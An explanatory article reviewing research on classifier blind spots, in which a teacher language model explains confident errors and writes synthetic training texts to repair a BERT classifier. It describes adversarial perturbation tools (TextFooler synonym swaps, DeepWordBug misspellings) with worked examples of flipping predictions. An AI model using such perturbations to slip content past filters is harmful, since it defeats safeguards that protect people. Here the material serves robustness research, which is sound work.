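# Using language models to describe a classifier's blind spots and write training examples for them

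## Confident errors and blind spots in classifiers

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for film reviews. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it outputs each label with a confidence score, which is meant to be the probability that the label is right. Some labels are wrong despite high confidence. Researchers call these errors unknown unknowns (UUs), and they call a region of similar inputs where such errors cluster a blind spot.

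A recent proposal for shrinking blind spots uses a second, larger language model, called the teacher model. The teacher model receives a text that the classifier has mislabelled, describes what may have caused the error, and writes new labelled texts that fit the description. The classifier is then retrained with those texts added to its training data. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) tested this on three text tasks in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, and had people do the teacher model's work for comparison. Whether the method works depends a good deal on how one counts the errors.

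### Confidence and calibration

In a task with two labels, the classifier computes a probability for each label, and the two add up to one. It predicts the label with the larger probability, and that probability is its confidence. Chen (2024) defines confidence this way in *Blind Spot Illumination in LLMs through Data Valuation and Synthetic Sample Generation*, a master's thesis that builds on the first version of the Lippmann study. For example, a review with 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative" gets the label "positive" with confidence 0.8.

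Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews at confidence 0.8. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of those labels are right. If only 60 are right, its confidence at that level is too high by 0.2. To calculate the calibration error for the whole classifier, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct labels in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If the classifier that got 60 right at confidence 0.8 also labels 100 reviews at confidence 0.6 and gets 60 of those right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.1.

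Lippmann and colleagues describe a model with blind spots as poorly calibrated. That is true inside the blind spot, but an average can hide the poor calibration. For example, a classifier that labels 100 reviews with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. If all 20 errors are sarcastic reviews, though, it may be wrong on every sarcastic review. Counting confident errors also has a weakness. Chen points out that if retraining lowers the classifier's confidence on all inputs, the count drops steeply even though the predictions are no better. Chen therefore reports accuracy and average confidence alongside the count.

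### What counts as an unknown unknown

Let *x* be a text, *y* its true label, *ŷ* the label the classifier predicts and *c* the confidence. In the definition that Lippmann and colleagues use, the prediction is an unknown unknown when

1. the label is wrong: *ŷ* ≠ *y*;
2. the confidence reaches a set threshold: *c* ≥ τ;
3. the true label is still *y*, if someone altered the text before the classifier saw it.

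The third condition matters because much of the research uses altered texts. If an edit replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a review, a classifier is right to change its prediction from positive to negative. Wrong predictions below the threshold are called known unknowns, because their low confidence is a warning that they may be wrong.

The usual confidence threshold is 0.65. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used it to select the predictions worth searching, and later studies adopted it. This is a low threshold in a two-label task, where the chosen label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so 0.65 is less than a third of the way from the minimum to 1. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would be wrong in 35 of every 100 predictions made at exactly 0.65, and all of those errors would count as confident. With ten labels,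 the same threshold is much more demanding, because a label can win with a probability just above 0.1. The count also treats an error at 0.66 the same as one at 0.99, and it drops an error whose confidence falls from 0.66 to 0.64 after retraining, even though the label is still wrong.

### Why confident errors gather, and why review misses them

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate the cause with an example about cats and dogs. The training images show black dogs, and cats that are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes, so a classifier can reach perfect training accuracy without using noses or whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The error comes from a gap in the training data, so the classifier repeats it on other examples from that gap.

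Chen attributes such gaps to bias in the data, imbalance between the classes and changes over time, all of which make the training data differ from the data the classifier receives in use. A blind spot may lie inside the region of another class, which is where the white dogs end up if the classifier uses only colour. It may also lie in a region the training data didn't cover, such as puppies for a breed classifier trained only on adult dogs.

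Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how strongly confident errors cluster. They grouped test items by their features and by the classifier's confidence, then calculated the entropy of the confident errors across the groups, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors. The errors clustered clearly, with entropy 32 to 37 per cent lower than when they shuffled the items at random among groups of the same sizes. However, they had made the gaps themselves in three of their four datasets, by deleting subgroups from the training data. In the fourth, they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The result shows that systematic gaps produce clustered errors, but it is harder to say how much of an ordinary classifier's confident error comes from such gaps.

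Routine checking tends to miss these errors because it uses confidence to decide what to review. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a photo that may or may not show a cat, where a person verifies the label only when the system's confidence is low. Active learning, the standard way of choosing which new examples people should label for training, often works on the same principle and finds known unknowns. In Chen's hospital example, a confident but wrong machine diagnosis may skip the second reader who would check a doubtful one.

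Checking at random avoids this bias but requires a lot of reading when the important cases are rare. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, give the example of a filter that looks for hate speech on web pages. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the filter is right on 95 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages, a checker would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter had passed as harmless. The checker would also find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged.

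### Three text tasks and two ways of disturbing a text

The Lippmann study uses three public datasets, each with two labels. IMDB holds film reviews, which the classifier labels positive or negative. MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, holds pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether they mean the same thing. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer. Lippmann and colleagues take the errors to be explained from the validation set and evaluate the retrained classifier on the test set.

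| Dataset | Task | Training | Validation | Test | Average words per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment of a review | 25,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 230 |
| MRPC | same meaning or not | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | 39 |
| QNLI | does the sentence answer the question | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | 38 |

A classifier with 90% accuracy mislabels only about 40 of the 408 MRPC validation pairs, and not all of those with high confidence. To find more errors, researchers use perturbations, which are small automatic changes to a text that should preserve its true label but may flip the prediction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that flip a correct prediction. Two tools can make these changes without access to the classifier's internal parameters.

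TextFooler finds the words that matter most to a classifier's prediction and replaces them with near-synonyms. Each replacement must be the same part of speech and keep the whole sentence close in meaning to the original. *Illuminating Blind Spots* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), the preprint of the later paper, gives an example. A sentiment classifier labels a message beginning "I'm honestly so sad" as negative with confidence 0.98. Changing only "sad" to "dejected" makes it label the message positive with confidence 0.94.

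DeepWordBug also ranks words by importance, but then scrambles or alters letters within the top-ranked words, keeping the number of edits small. In Chen's illustration, "a special place in my heart", written about a film, becomes "a spceial plcae in my herat". The prediction changes from positive at 80 per cent to negative at 70 per cent, although a human reader has little trouble with the misspellings.

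Both tools stop once the label flips, which affects what the error counts measure. Every successful perturbation turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the first condition of the definition is met automatically. Whether the result is an unknown unknown then depends on the confidence the classifier happens to output when the label flips, and on whether the true label is unchanged. Lippmann and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen perturbed texts and found none whose true label had changed, though a sample of this size cannot exclude a rate of two or three per cent. Because the tools search for failures, the texts are also full of odd synonyms and scrambled letters, unlike most of the text a classifier processes in use.

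### Finding confident errors, 2011 to 2021

Attenberg and colleagues were the first researchers to look for unknown unknowns. They presented their system at a workshop in 2011 and published a journal article on it in 2015. They paid workers on an online job market to submit web pages that the workers expected a classifier to get wrong, and other, trusted people judged whether they had succeeded. In early designs, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether a page had fooled the classifier, so the team began showing the classifier's label immediately. Workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find and of little interest, so the team split the job by type of error. In the final design, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents a page.

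For hate speech, 27 per cent of the pages that workers submitted were errors, against 9 per cent of the pages in a conventional check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25 and 16 per cent. A quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100 per cent confidence, whereas the conventional check mostly found near misses. Attenberg and colleagues then trained a new model only on the errors, to see whether it could distinguish the offensive pages that the classifier had passed from the harmless pages it had flagged. The model would have had little to learn if the errors were unrelated. They concluded that the errors formed coherent areas that the classifier had missed. They were cautious about repair because, although some learning methods gain a lot from extra weight on past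 mistakes, oversampling a model's biggest mistakes can also ruin its training.

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people a smaller role, labelling items that an algorithm selects. The algorithm groups the confident predictions by similarity, then decides which group to draw each item from. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown odds. The algorithm must balance drawing from groups that have yielded errors against drawing from groups that have been explored little. Each confident error earns one point, minus a fraction of the cost of checking. On the pet images, the method beat both checking items at random and checking the lowest-confidence items first. It drew often from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and less from the white cats that the training data had included. Chen notes a drawback of the scoring,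 which is that every error earns the same point, so kinds of error that nobody has seen yet are not favoured.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (Vandenhof, 2019) combines the two lines of work. An algorithm extracts readable rules that approximate how the classifier reaches its confident predictions, and workers try to produce an example that contradicts a rule.

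In 2021, research moved from finding errors to training on them. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini used photographs of six kinds of object and removed three kinds from the training set. A classifier trained on only zebras, birds and trains could label an aeroplane "bird" with confidence 0.999. To find likely errors, they compared how similar images were in the classifier's features with how similar people's descriptions of them were. In each round, they took the 100 images where the two disagreed most, labelled them using the human descriptions, added them to the training set and retrained the classifier.

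In the version that added only images of the missing kinds, the classifier mislabelled all 529 test images of those kinds at the start and 95 of 520 by the ninth round. It was also no longer highly confident in many of the remaining errors, which Han and colleagues count as progress because a reviewer can then catch them. Errors on the three original kinds roughly doubled over the same rounds, from 29 to 59 in about 500. This setting favours the repair because whole classes were absent, so almost any correctly labelled aeroplane supplied something the classifier lacked, whereas a text classifier that stumbles over "dejected" has already seen plenty of negative reviews.

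Lippmann and colleagues use a simplified form of this procedure as their relabelling baseline. They pool the errors already found, attach the correct labels and retrain once, which modestly lowers the number of confident errors. They object that relabelling reaches only blind spots already found, and they think the errors found are unlikely to generalise to unseen ones. Han's figures suggest that this goes too far, because labels for some aeroplanes clearly helped with other aeroplanes, as one would expect if errors cluster. The objection is stronger for regions where no error has yet been found, because there are no examples to relabel. For such regions, Lippmann and colleagues ask for a second hypothesis that proposes a different cause of error from the first.

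## From one misclassified example to hypotheses and new training examples

Lippmann and colleagues turn each confident error they select into two new training examples. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find texts that the classifier mislabels with a confidence of at least 0.65.
2. Give the teacher model one of these texts together with its unaltered original, and ask what caused the error. The answer is the generative hypothesis.
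3. Ask for a different possible cause of error on the same topic. The answer is the exploration hypothesis.
4. Ask for one new text, with a label, from each hypothesis.
5. Discard new texts that fail two automatic checks.
6. Add the rest to the original training data and retrain the classifier.

The teacher model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model much weaker than current ones. Lippmann and colleagues chose it because it was more capable than the classifiers they wanted to repair. In the preprint, they report a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. They left worked examples out of their prompts because these made the new texts too similar, even at higher temperatures. The people who did the same work for comparison each received two worked examples.

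### Collecting the errors

The classifier begins as a general language model such as BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is small by present standards. Lippmann and colleagues fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled examples for one task, then run it on the validation set. The classifier has not trained on these texts, so its errors should resemble those it would make on new data. They also alter texts with TextFooler or DeepWordBug to obtain more errors.

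They illustrate the later steps with the message in which "dejected" replaces "sad", which the classifier labels positive with confidence 0.94.

Lippmann and colleagues regard the alterations as optional. If the classifier gets an unaltered text wrong, the teacher model would receive that text alone. However, all three published prompts refer to a pair of texts, and on some validation sets the classifier makes fewer errors than the method needs. For QNLI, the method needs about 1,047 errors, one for each generative hypothesis, but a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy makes only about 550 on the validation set. Altering the texts produces more than enough errors, and Chen says that Lippmann and colleagues chose among them at random.

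In the preprint, Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that the errors come only from swapped synonyms and changed characters, which biases the hypotheses and new texts towards such errors. A sentiment classifier might fail badly on sarcasm, for example, but produce few pairs that would help the teacher model identify the problem.

### The generative hypothesis

The prompt for the generative hypothesis first describes an original text and a perturbed version, whose changes may follow a pattern to do with meaning, syntax, specific words or something else. According to the prompt, this pattern led a classification algorithm that had not trained on either text to mislabel the text with high confidence. The prompt then names the task and gives both texts. The teacher model must state a specific hypothesis about the pattern and give its reasoning under a separate heading.

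The list of possible patterns is meant to guide the teacher model without restricting it to fixed categories. The sentence about training is presumably there to rule out the possibility that the classifier had memorised a wrong label for the text. The separate headings are useful because only the hypothesis goes into the later prompts. Lippmann and colleagues found that this separation gave clearer answers. They also report that asking for reasoning improved performance, but give no figures for this.

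For the message about sadness, the generative hypothesis is that the classifier may be sensitive to less common word choices, such as "dejected" instead of "sad". If this is right, the classifier may also fail on "forlorn" or "downcast", and new training examples with uncommon words for sadness could fix these errors as a group.

But the teacher model has only one pair, with no information about how the classifier labels "forlorn" or whether it labels other messages containing "dejected" correctly. Another explanation fits the pair just as well. "Sad" may have been the only word in the message that the classifier treated as clearly negative, so replacing it with any other word might flip the prediction. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy", a common word, would help test this. If the classifier still predicted "positive", the rarity of "dejected" would be a poor explanation.

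Lippmann and colleagues want hypotheses that apply to several errors. They write of characteristics that errors share, and in the preprint they say they remind the teacher model to generalise to similar errors. The published prompt has no such reminder apart from the word "pattern", and its request for a specific hypothesis would, if anything, discourage generalising. Showing the teacher model ten errors at once, along with some similar texts that the classifier gets right, would give it a better basis for finding what the errors have in common.

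The prompt also omits the labels and the confidence. The missing labels matter less in a task with two labels, because the teacher model can infer the direction of the error if it classifies the text correctly itself. But it cannot distinguish an error made at 0.94 confidence from one made at 0.66. The prompt also doesn't mention any marking of the changed words, which human participants saw in double square brackets. In a 230-word film review, the teacher model may have to find a single changed adjective before it can explain the error.

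Explaining some errors also requires knowledge that the teacher model may not apply. One alteration changed the date "June 15" to "John 15". A crowdworker recognised a reference to the Bible, which GPT-3.5 missed. Lippmann and colleagues call the biblical reference the most likely cause of the error, but the classifier could simply have reacted to a person's name in place of a month. They describe no further test that would separate these explanations.

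### The exploration hypothesis

The prompt for the exploration hypothesis repeats most of the description and adds the generative hypothesis. The teacher model must propose a new hypothesis on the same topic, but for a different pattern that could also cause a misclassification. Lippmann and colleagues ask for a different pattern to reach undiscovered blind spots, and they keep the topic the same so that the teacher model does not stray too far.

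In the example, the exploration hypothesis is that the classifier may be sensitive to the word "despairing" because it departs from familiar syntactic patterns in the training data. This hardly differs from the generative hypothesis, which already covers "despairing" as an uncommon word for sadness, and swapping one adjective for another does not change the syntax. A new example with "despairing" might well help the classifier, but probably with the blind spot already found.

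Asking for a second cause has a more general problem. The classifier labelled the original text correctly, and the perturbed text differs only in the changed words, so whatever flipped the prediction must involve those words. A second hypothesis can describe the same change in another way, which is useful when the first description is wrong. If it doesn't, it has to name a cause for which the pair gives no evidence. Such a guess may still be good, but it is based on the teacher model's general knowledge of how classifiers fail, not on anything this classifier did.

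A film review shows how this can go wrong. After an alteration changed "appalling" to "horrifying", the teacher model's generative hypothesis was that the two words differ slightly in intensity. Its exploration hypothesis was that the word "hypocrite" may have caused the error, because people may disagree about whether the person in question is one. The preprint prints these hypotheses without the review. If "hypocrite" appears in the review, it was also there when the classifier gave the right answer, so it can at most have contributed to the error. If it does not appear, it cannot have caused the error at all. (The conference paper prints this hypothesis beneath a different pair, in which "thoughtless" replaces "haphazard", but the preprint shows that it did not come from that pair.)

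The teacher model's input at this step is also unclear. Both Lippmann and colleagues and Chen say the model works from the two texts and the generative hypothesis, but the published prompt has slots only for the hypothesis and the task. The texts may have remained in the conversation from the previous step. If they did not, the teacher model wrote its exploration hypothesis without access to the error it was supposed to extend.

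### Three sets of names for the same two hypotheses

The names of the hypotheses changed twice in about eighteen months, which makes the literature harder to follow than it needs to be.

| Work | Cause of the error found | A different possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lippmann and colleagues, preprint, March 2024 | abstraction | exploration |
| Chen, master's thesis, April 2024 | generative hypothesis | exploration hypothesis |
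| Lippmann and colleagues, conference paper, 2025 | abstraction | extrapolation |

The conference paper changed the preprint's term "exploration" to "extrapolation", but the prompts barely changed, so the new term does not reflect a new procedure. "Extrapolation" is arguably more accurate. In Lakkaraju's work, exploring meant checking the classifier on items from neglected groups. Here the teacher model extends an existing hypothesis without any new observation of the classifier. Chen still uses the older contrast, describing one new text as exploiting a known blind spot and the other as exploring for an unknown one.

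Chen's thesis does not reprint its prompts, but an appendix notes that Chen took them directly from Lippmann and colleagues. Chen used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher model, and collected errors by altering texts from the training set instead of the validation set. Chen had to attack about 5 per cent of the training texts to get enough confident errors. Because the classifier had trained on the original texts, one sentence in the borrowed prompts no longer fits. Chen's errors may also be less informative about new data, since each is a small edit away from a text that the classifier had already learned.

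### Writing and labelling the new texts

For each hypothesis, the teacher model writes one new text. According to the generation prompt, the text should consist of one or more sentences that relate to the task and could have a similar effect on the classifier. It should be varied and detailed, follow the logic of the hypothesis and exactly match the format of the original pair. The teacher model must also give a label and its reasoning.

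The instruction about format matters because the new texts have to be usable as training data. A film review classifier needs reviews, and the MRPC classifier needs pairs of sentences. The request for variety should discourage the teacher model from returning the misclassified text with a few words changed, which would add little beyond the relabelling baseline.

The teacher model used the generative hypothesis in the example to write a short statement beginning "Dejected doesn't even begin to describe my state of mind." It used the exploration hypothesis to write a sentence about "despairing farmers" whose crops wither in a drought. Lippmann and colleagues do not print the labels, but both texts would presumably count as negative. The first text puts the problem word, "dejected", in a new setting, as the method needs. But the hypothesis was about uncommon words in general, and with only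 one text per hypothesis, the classifier may learn about "dejected" and nothing about "forlorn".

The farmers example is less clearly a success. It describes an unhappy scene, whereas the message that started the process stated the writer's own feelings. It also contains other strong cues, such as the withering crops and the "relentless" drought, so a classifier could label it correctly without learning anything about the word "despairing".

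The published generation prompt also has no slot for the original pair, but in this case there is good evidence that the teacher model had access to it. In the example where "thoughtless" replaces "haphazard", the original review complains about footage of highways and planes. The teacher model's new review, of the film *Skyward Dreams*, complains about thoughtless stock footage that includes "planes flying overhead". That phrase is in the original review but not in the hypothesis, so the teacher model must have taken it from the pair.

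The label is a weaker point, because it comes from the teacher model and Lippmann and colleagues describe no independent check of it. In the relabelling baseline, by contrast, an altered text keeps the original's dataset label. The text written from the "hypocrite" hypothesis, for example, describes a film's protagonist as "a true hypocrite" who preaches loyalty and betrays his friends. The part that Lippmann and colleagues print describes the plot, and someone who loved the film could have written it. If the teacher model labels such a text negative, the classifier learns to treat an unpleasant character as a sign of a bad film.

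Wrong labels are likely to be more common in these texts than in ordinary ones. The teacher model is meant to write texts that are hard for a classifier, and one way to do that is to make them ambiguous. Individual mistakes also matter because the method adds few examples. It adds only 73 to MRPC, so seven wrong labels would affect almost a tenth of them.

Chen also found formatting problems, especially on an additional dataset of spam emails. About ten outputs contained more than one text, label or explanation, and Chen kept only the last text in each. Some outputs only named the change the teacher model would make, without writing out a full text. Chen discarded five of the 630 texts for the email dataset because they lacked a label and reasoning. The prompt may have encouraged some of these problems, since it asks for one new text in exactly the format of a pair. The problems affected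 a small minority of the texts, and a newer teacher model would probably produce fewer of them.

### The two filters

Lippmann and colleagues apply two automatic checks. The first requires every hypothesis and every new text to have at least 40 characters. The opening sentence of the altered message, "I'm honestly so dejected, you know", would be too short on its own.

The other check uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. It represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities. In the conference paper, Lippmann and colleagues compare each new text with texts from the training set and discard the new text if the score is below 0.5.

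Both checks are meant to remove nonsense, repetition and bad-faith answers. Lippmann and colleagues say they are not trying to select the best texts. Neither check can detect a wrong label or a wrong hypothesis. The similarity check works slightly against the method's aim, because blind spots often lie where the training data has gaps, and a text from such a gap may look unlike the training data. In the preprint, Lippmann and colleagues defend the threshold of 0.5 as a good balance between accuracy and diversity. They do not report how many texts it removed.

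The preprint also describes the check differently. In that version, the comparison is with texts and hand-written hypotheses from a smaller experiment, and the teacher model replaces any text that fails. That experiment used only film reviews, which would be an odd standard for QNLI's question-answering texts. Yet both versions report the same counts of confident errors for BERT after retraining. The most likely explanation is that only the description changed, not the data, so it is uncertain which comparison produced the published results.

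### Mixing the new texts with the original data

Let *D* be the original training set. Each synthetic example consists of a new text *x*ₛ and the label *y*ₛ that the teacher model gave it. The extended training set *E* is

*E* = *D* ∪ {(*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ)},

where the set in braces contains all the synthetic examples that passed the filters. In other words, Lippmann and colleagues keep all the original data and add to it.

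The number of hypotheses of each kind is 1 per cent of the size of the training set. Each hypothesis yields one text, so the two kinds together add 2 per cent to the training set.

| Dataset | Original training examples | Hypotheses of each kind | Synthetic examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,668 | about 37 | 73 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 250 | 500 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | about 1,047 | 2,095 |

Lippmann and colleagues chose these numbers to balance the amount of computation against effect, and they leave finding the best split between the two kinds of hypothesis to later work. They report no experiment using only one kind, so any improvement after retraining could come mostly from either the generative or the exploration hypotheses.

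Keeping the original data protects what the classifier already does well. A classifier trained only on 73 difficult pairs would have little chance of learning the task. Synthetic examples are a small part of the mixture, with an average of between one and two in each batch of 64 texts that BERT trains on. The classifier trains on the whole set, including each synthetic example, ten times.

Chen shuffles the extended set before training so that the synthetic examples do not all come at the end, and also tries weighting examples by their estimated value for training. Lippmann and colleagues mention neither step. It is also unclear where their retraining starts, because they describe it both as training the existing classifier further and as retraining it on the extended set. Further training would also give the classifier more passes through the original data, which could affect the comparison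 with the original classifier.

### No test before training

In the published procedure, Lippmann and colleagues don't run a new text through the classifier before adding it to the training data, so they don't find out whether the classifier gets the text wrong or whether the hypothesis behind it is correct. Checking would take little compute. For QNLI, it would take 2,095 predictions, while retraining BERT takes ten passes through more than 100,000 examples.

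A text that the classifier already labels correctly has much less effect on training than one it mislabels. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the loss on one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the classifier's probability for the correct label. Training adjusts the classifier's score for that label in proportion to 1 − *p*. The classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.94 for the altered message, so *p* for the correct label, "negative", was 0.06 and the adjustment is proportional to 0.94. If the classifier already labels the sentence about the farmers negative with probability 0.98, the adjustment is proportional to 0.02, which is 47 times smaller, and adding the sentence to the training data would change almost nothing.

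However, keeping every text on which the classifier and the teacher model disagree would be a mistake, because the teacher model may be the one that is wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new texts have a wrong label, and that the classifier is right on 90 per cent of all texts. It would disagree with the teacher model on about 9.5 of the 95 correctly labelled texts and about 4.5 of the 5 wrongly labelled ones. Nearly a third of the selected texts would then have wrong labels, compared with a twentieth before selection. For the test to be useful, a person or another model would also need to check the labels.

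Testing the hypothesis itself takes more than one text. For the hypothesis about uncommon words, one could write twenty messages with words such as "forlorn" and twenty matching messages with "sad", then compare how often the classifier fails on each group. If it failed equally often on both, the hypothesis would be wrong, and training on examples written from it would make little sense. Some other methods do check a hypothesis this way before using it.

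Lippmann and colleagues instead rely on the results of retraining. Confident errors became less frequent in nearly all their comparisons, which they fairly describe as indirect evidence that the method reached some blind spots. The hypotheses could still be wrong, because the new texts might help for other reasons. For instance, the new texts add vocabulary, and training on any texts with unusual words might make a classifier less sensitive to swapped synonyms.

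In later work from the same research group, models improved after training on written-out reasoning that led to wrong answers, when the reasoning had the right style (Lippmann, 2026, *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling*, doctoral thesis, TU Delft, defended 1 June 2026). Repairing a classifier is a different task, but this result is a reason not to infer from better performance that the explanations behind the training data were correct.

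The thesis also covers the work on blind spots, in the first part of its third chapter. The headings there closely follow the conference paper, from creating hypotheses to generating texts and evaluating the results. Neither those headings nor the thesis summary mentions testing the hypotheses before training. Lippmann recommends checking whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, but in connection with the reasoning experiments. A more direct check for blind spots is to create one deliberately, so that the researchers know the right hypothesis before they begin.

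## Experiments in which the cause of the errors is known

To create a blind spot deliberately, a researcher deletes or mislabels part of the training data, trains a classifier on the result, and checks that it fails where expected. Researchers can also use a dataset with a documented flaw, such as a set of chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube in the chest. In both cases, the researcher can check whether a person or a language model finds the right explanation, and can count errors inside the blind spot before and after a repair.

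Lippmann and colleagues report a small experiment of this kind in an appendix and compare it to a sanity check. The experiment tests the repair but not the explanation.

### Deleting reviews that contain chosen words

The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a text one word at a time. Lippmann and colleagues chose it because it has no pretraining, so it depends much more than BERT does on the film reviews it is trained on. BERT's pretraining covers words like "dreadful" even if few of those reviews contain them.

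They drew 600 positive and 600 negative words at random from published word lists. They trained one classifier after deleting every IMDB training review that contained any of the negative words. This classifier has little chance to learn that those words signal a bad review, so it should label some bad reviews positive. For a second classifier, they deleted the reviews with positive words, which should have the opposite effect. For a third, they deleted the reviews that contained words from half of each list. For comparison, they trained one classifier after deleting reviews at random and one on the full dataset.

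Lippmann and colleagues then hand-wrote hypotheses that precisely described the gaps, and the teacher model wrote film-review sentences to fit each hypothesis. They retrained the classifiers, attacked the test reviews with TextFooler and counted the confident errors.

| Training reviews deleted | Reviews left | Accuracy before / after (%) | UUs before | UUs after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
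| none | 25,000 | 88.03 / 88.03 | 1,725 | 784 | 54.6% |
| at random | 2,500 | 78.55 / 78.61 | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31.5% |
| with positive words | 2,439 | 75.10 / 74.25 | 4,607 | 1,201 | 73.9% |
| with negative words | 3,138 | 76.64 / 77.38 | 4,394 | 845 | 80.8% |
| with either (half of each list) | 2,438 | 74.17 / 74.81 | 9,231 | 2,331 | 74.7% |

Random deletion is the fairest comparison, because the classifiers with planted gaps also had only about a tenth of the original reviews. Confident errors fell by 74 to 81 per cent in the classifiers with planted gaps and by 31 per cent after random deletion. This suggests that the new texts helped more when there was a real gap to describe.

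But most of the errors that disappeared after retraining on the new texts probably had little to do with the gap the deletions created. Cutting the training set to a random tenth added 2,060 confident errors. Deleting reviews with positive words produced only 822 more than random deletion did, and deleting reviews with negative words only 609 more. Retraining then removed 3,406 errors in the first case and 3,549 in the second. Both classifiers ended up with fewer confident errors than the classifier trained on all 25,000 reviews had at the start, although their accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower.

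The results for the classifier trained on the full data support the same conclusion. It had no planted gap, yet its confident errors fell by more than half. Lippmann and colleagues do not say which hypotheses they used for this classifier or for the one with random deletions, where there was no pattern to describe.

Retraining mostly changed the classifier's confidence. Accuracy moved by less than one point in every row, and the share of reviews that TextFooler flipped moved by less than two, but far fewer of the wrong labels reached a confidence of 0.65. That has some value, since a reviewer is more likely to check a low-confidence label. However, as Chen warned, the count would also drop if the classifier had become less confident about everything. The average confidence on unaltered reviews would help show whether this happened, but the appendix does not give it.

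The flip rate is probably a share of all test reviews, not just those the classifier labelled correctly. Before retraining, it almost exactly matches accuracy for the four classifiers trained on fewer reviews (both are 76.64 per cent for the classifier without negative words), as it would if TextFooler flipped nearly every correct prediction. For the classifier trained on all the reviews, the flip rate was 82 per cent and accuracy was 88 per cent, so TextFooler failed to flip some correct predictions. Lippmann and colleagues note that the flip rate falls as the training data becomes more biased, and take this to mean that the classifiers become more robust in general. But if the rate is a share of all reviews, it fell because the biased classifiers had fewer correct predictions to flip, and TextFooler flipped a larger share of them.

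On this reading, the last row also looks odd. If the test set held 12,500 reviews, as in the main study, TextFooler flipped about 9,240 predictions of the classifier trained without either kind of word. All but about ten of those flips would be confident errors, compared with roughly half for the classifiers that lost only one kind of word. Yet this classifier had about as much training data as the others, and its deletions used 600 words in total, as did those for each of the other two.

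The planted and random deletions also differ in ways unrelated to vocabulary. About nine in ten reviews contained at least one of the chosen words, so the remaining reviews were probably short. Deleting reviews with negative words must also have removed more unfavourable reviews than favourable ones. A classifier trained on short, mostly favourable reviews may make errors that have little to do with the missing words.

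Two additions would have made the experiment much more informative. A separate count for test reviews that contain the deleted words would show whether the planted gap closed. A control group of generated reviews written without a hypothesis would show how much of the improvement came from the hypotheses. Without that control, part of the improvement might come from simply adding film-review text, especially with so little original data. Lippmann and colleagues do not say how many texts they added. If it was 500, as for IMDB in the main study, the new texts made up about a sixth of the extended training set.

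This experiment tests only half of the method. The people who wrote the hypotheses had deleted the reviews themselves, so they already knew the cause of the errors. The experiment provides no evidence on whether GPT-3.5 or a crowdworker could have inferred that cause from an error.

### Whether planted blind spots resemble natural ones

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, planted blind spots with tighter control. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained classifiers to detect whether a picture contained a square. They mislabelled every training picture in a chosen group, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. They confirmed that the classifiers were right about 99 per cent of the time outside these groups and almost never inside them.

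Plumb and colleagues used 100 such classifiers, each with one to three blind spots, to compare four algorithms that search for groups of similar errors. The best algorithm, PlaneSpot, which they designed, found 88 per cent of the blind spots on average, and the worst found 43 per cent. All four did worse when a classifier had more than one blind spot, which matters because most earlier tests used classifiers with only one.

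On photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, the same algorithms found only 9 to 48 per cent of the planted blind spots, even though Plumb and colleagues had relaxed the criterion for counting one as found. An algorithm called Domino did much better on the photographs than one called Spotlight, which had beaten it on the generated pictures.

Planting the blind spots was also less reliable with photographs. In 25 of 90 attempts, the classifier did not learn all the intended blind spots, and Plumb and colleagues left these cases out. Lippmann and colleagues do not report checking individual gaps in this way, only that the total number of confident errors rose. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether a blind spot made from wrong labels behaves like one that arises naturally.

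A recent result from a different task gives some reason to doubt that findings on injected errors carry over to natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compares ways to find the step at which an AI system's multi-step run went wrong. When researchers had injected the error, a detector that used the words of each step found it in 64 per cent of cases, and a detector that used only the structure of the run found it in 45 per cent. For natural errors, the figures were 58 and 63 per cent, a difference well within the uncertainty. Testing only on injected errors would therefore have made the words seem far more useful than they were. Experiments that create blind spots from word lists carry a similar risk, because they favour explanations about individual words.

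### How often people's hypotheses hold up

The cause of a natural error is not known, but researchers can still test a proposed cause on new examples, such as photographs taken of stop signs in snow.

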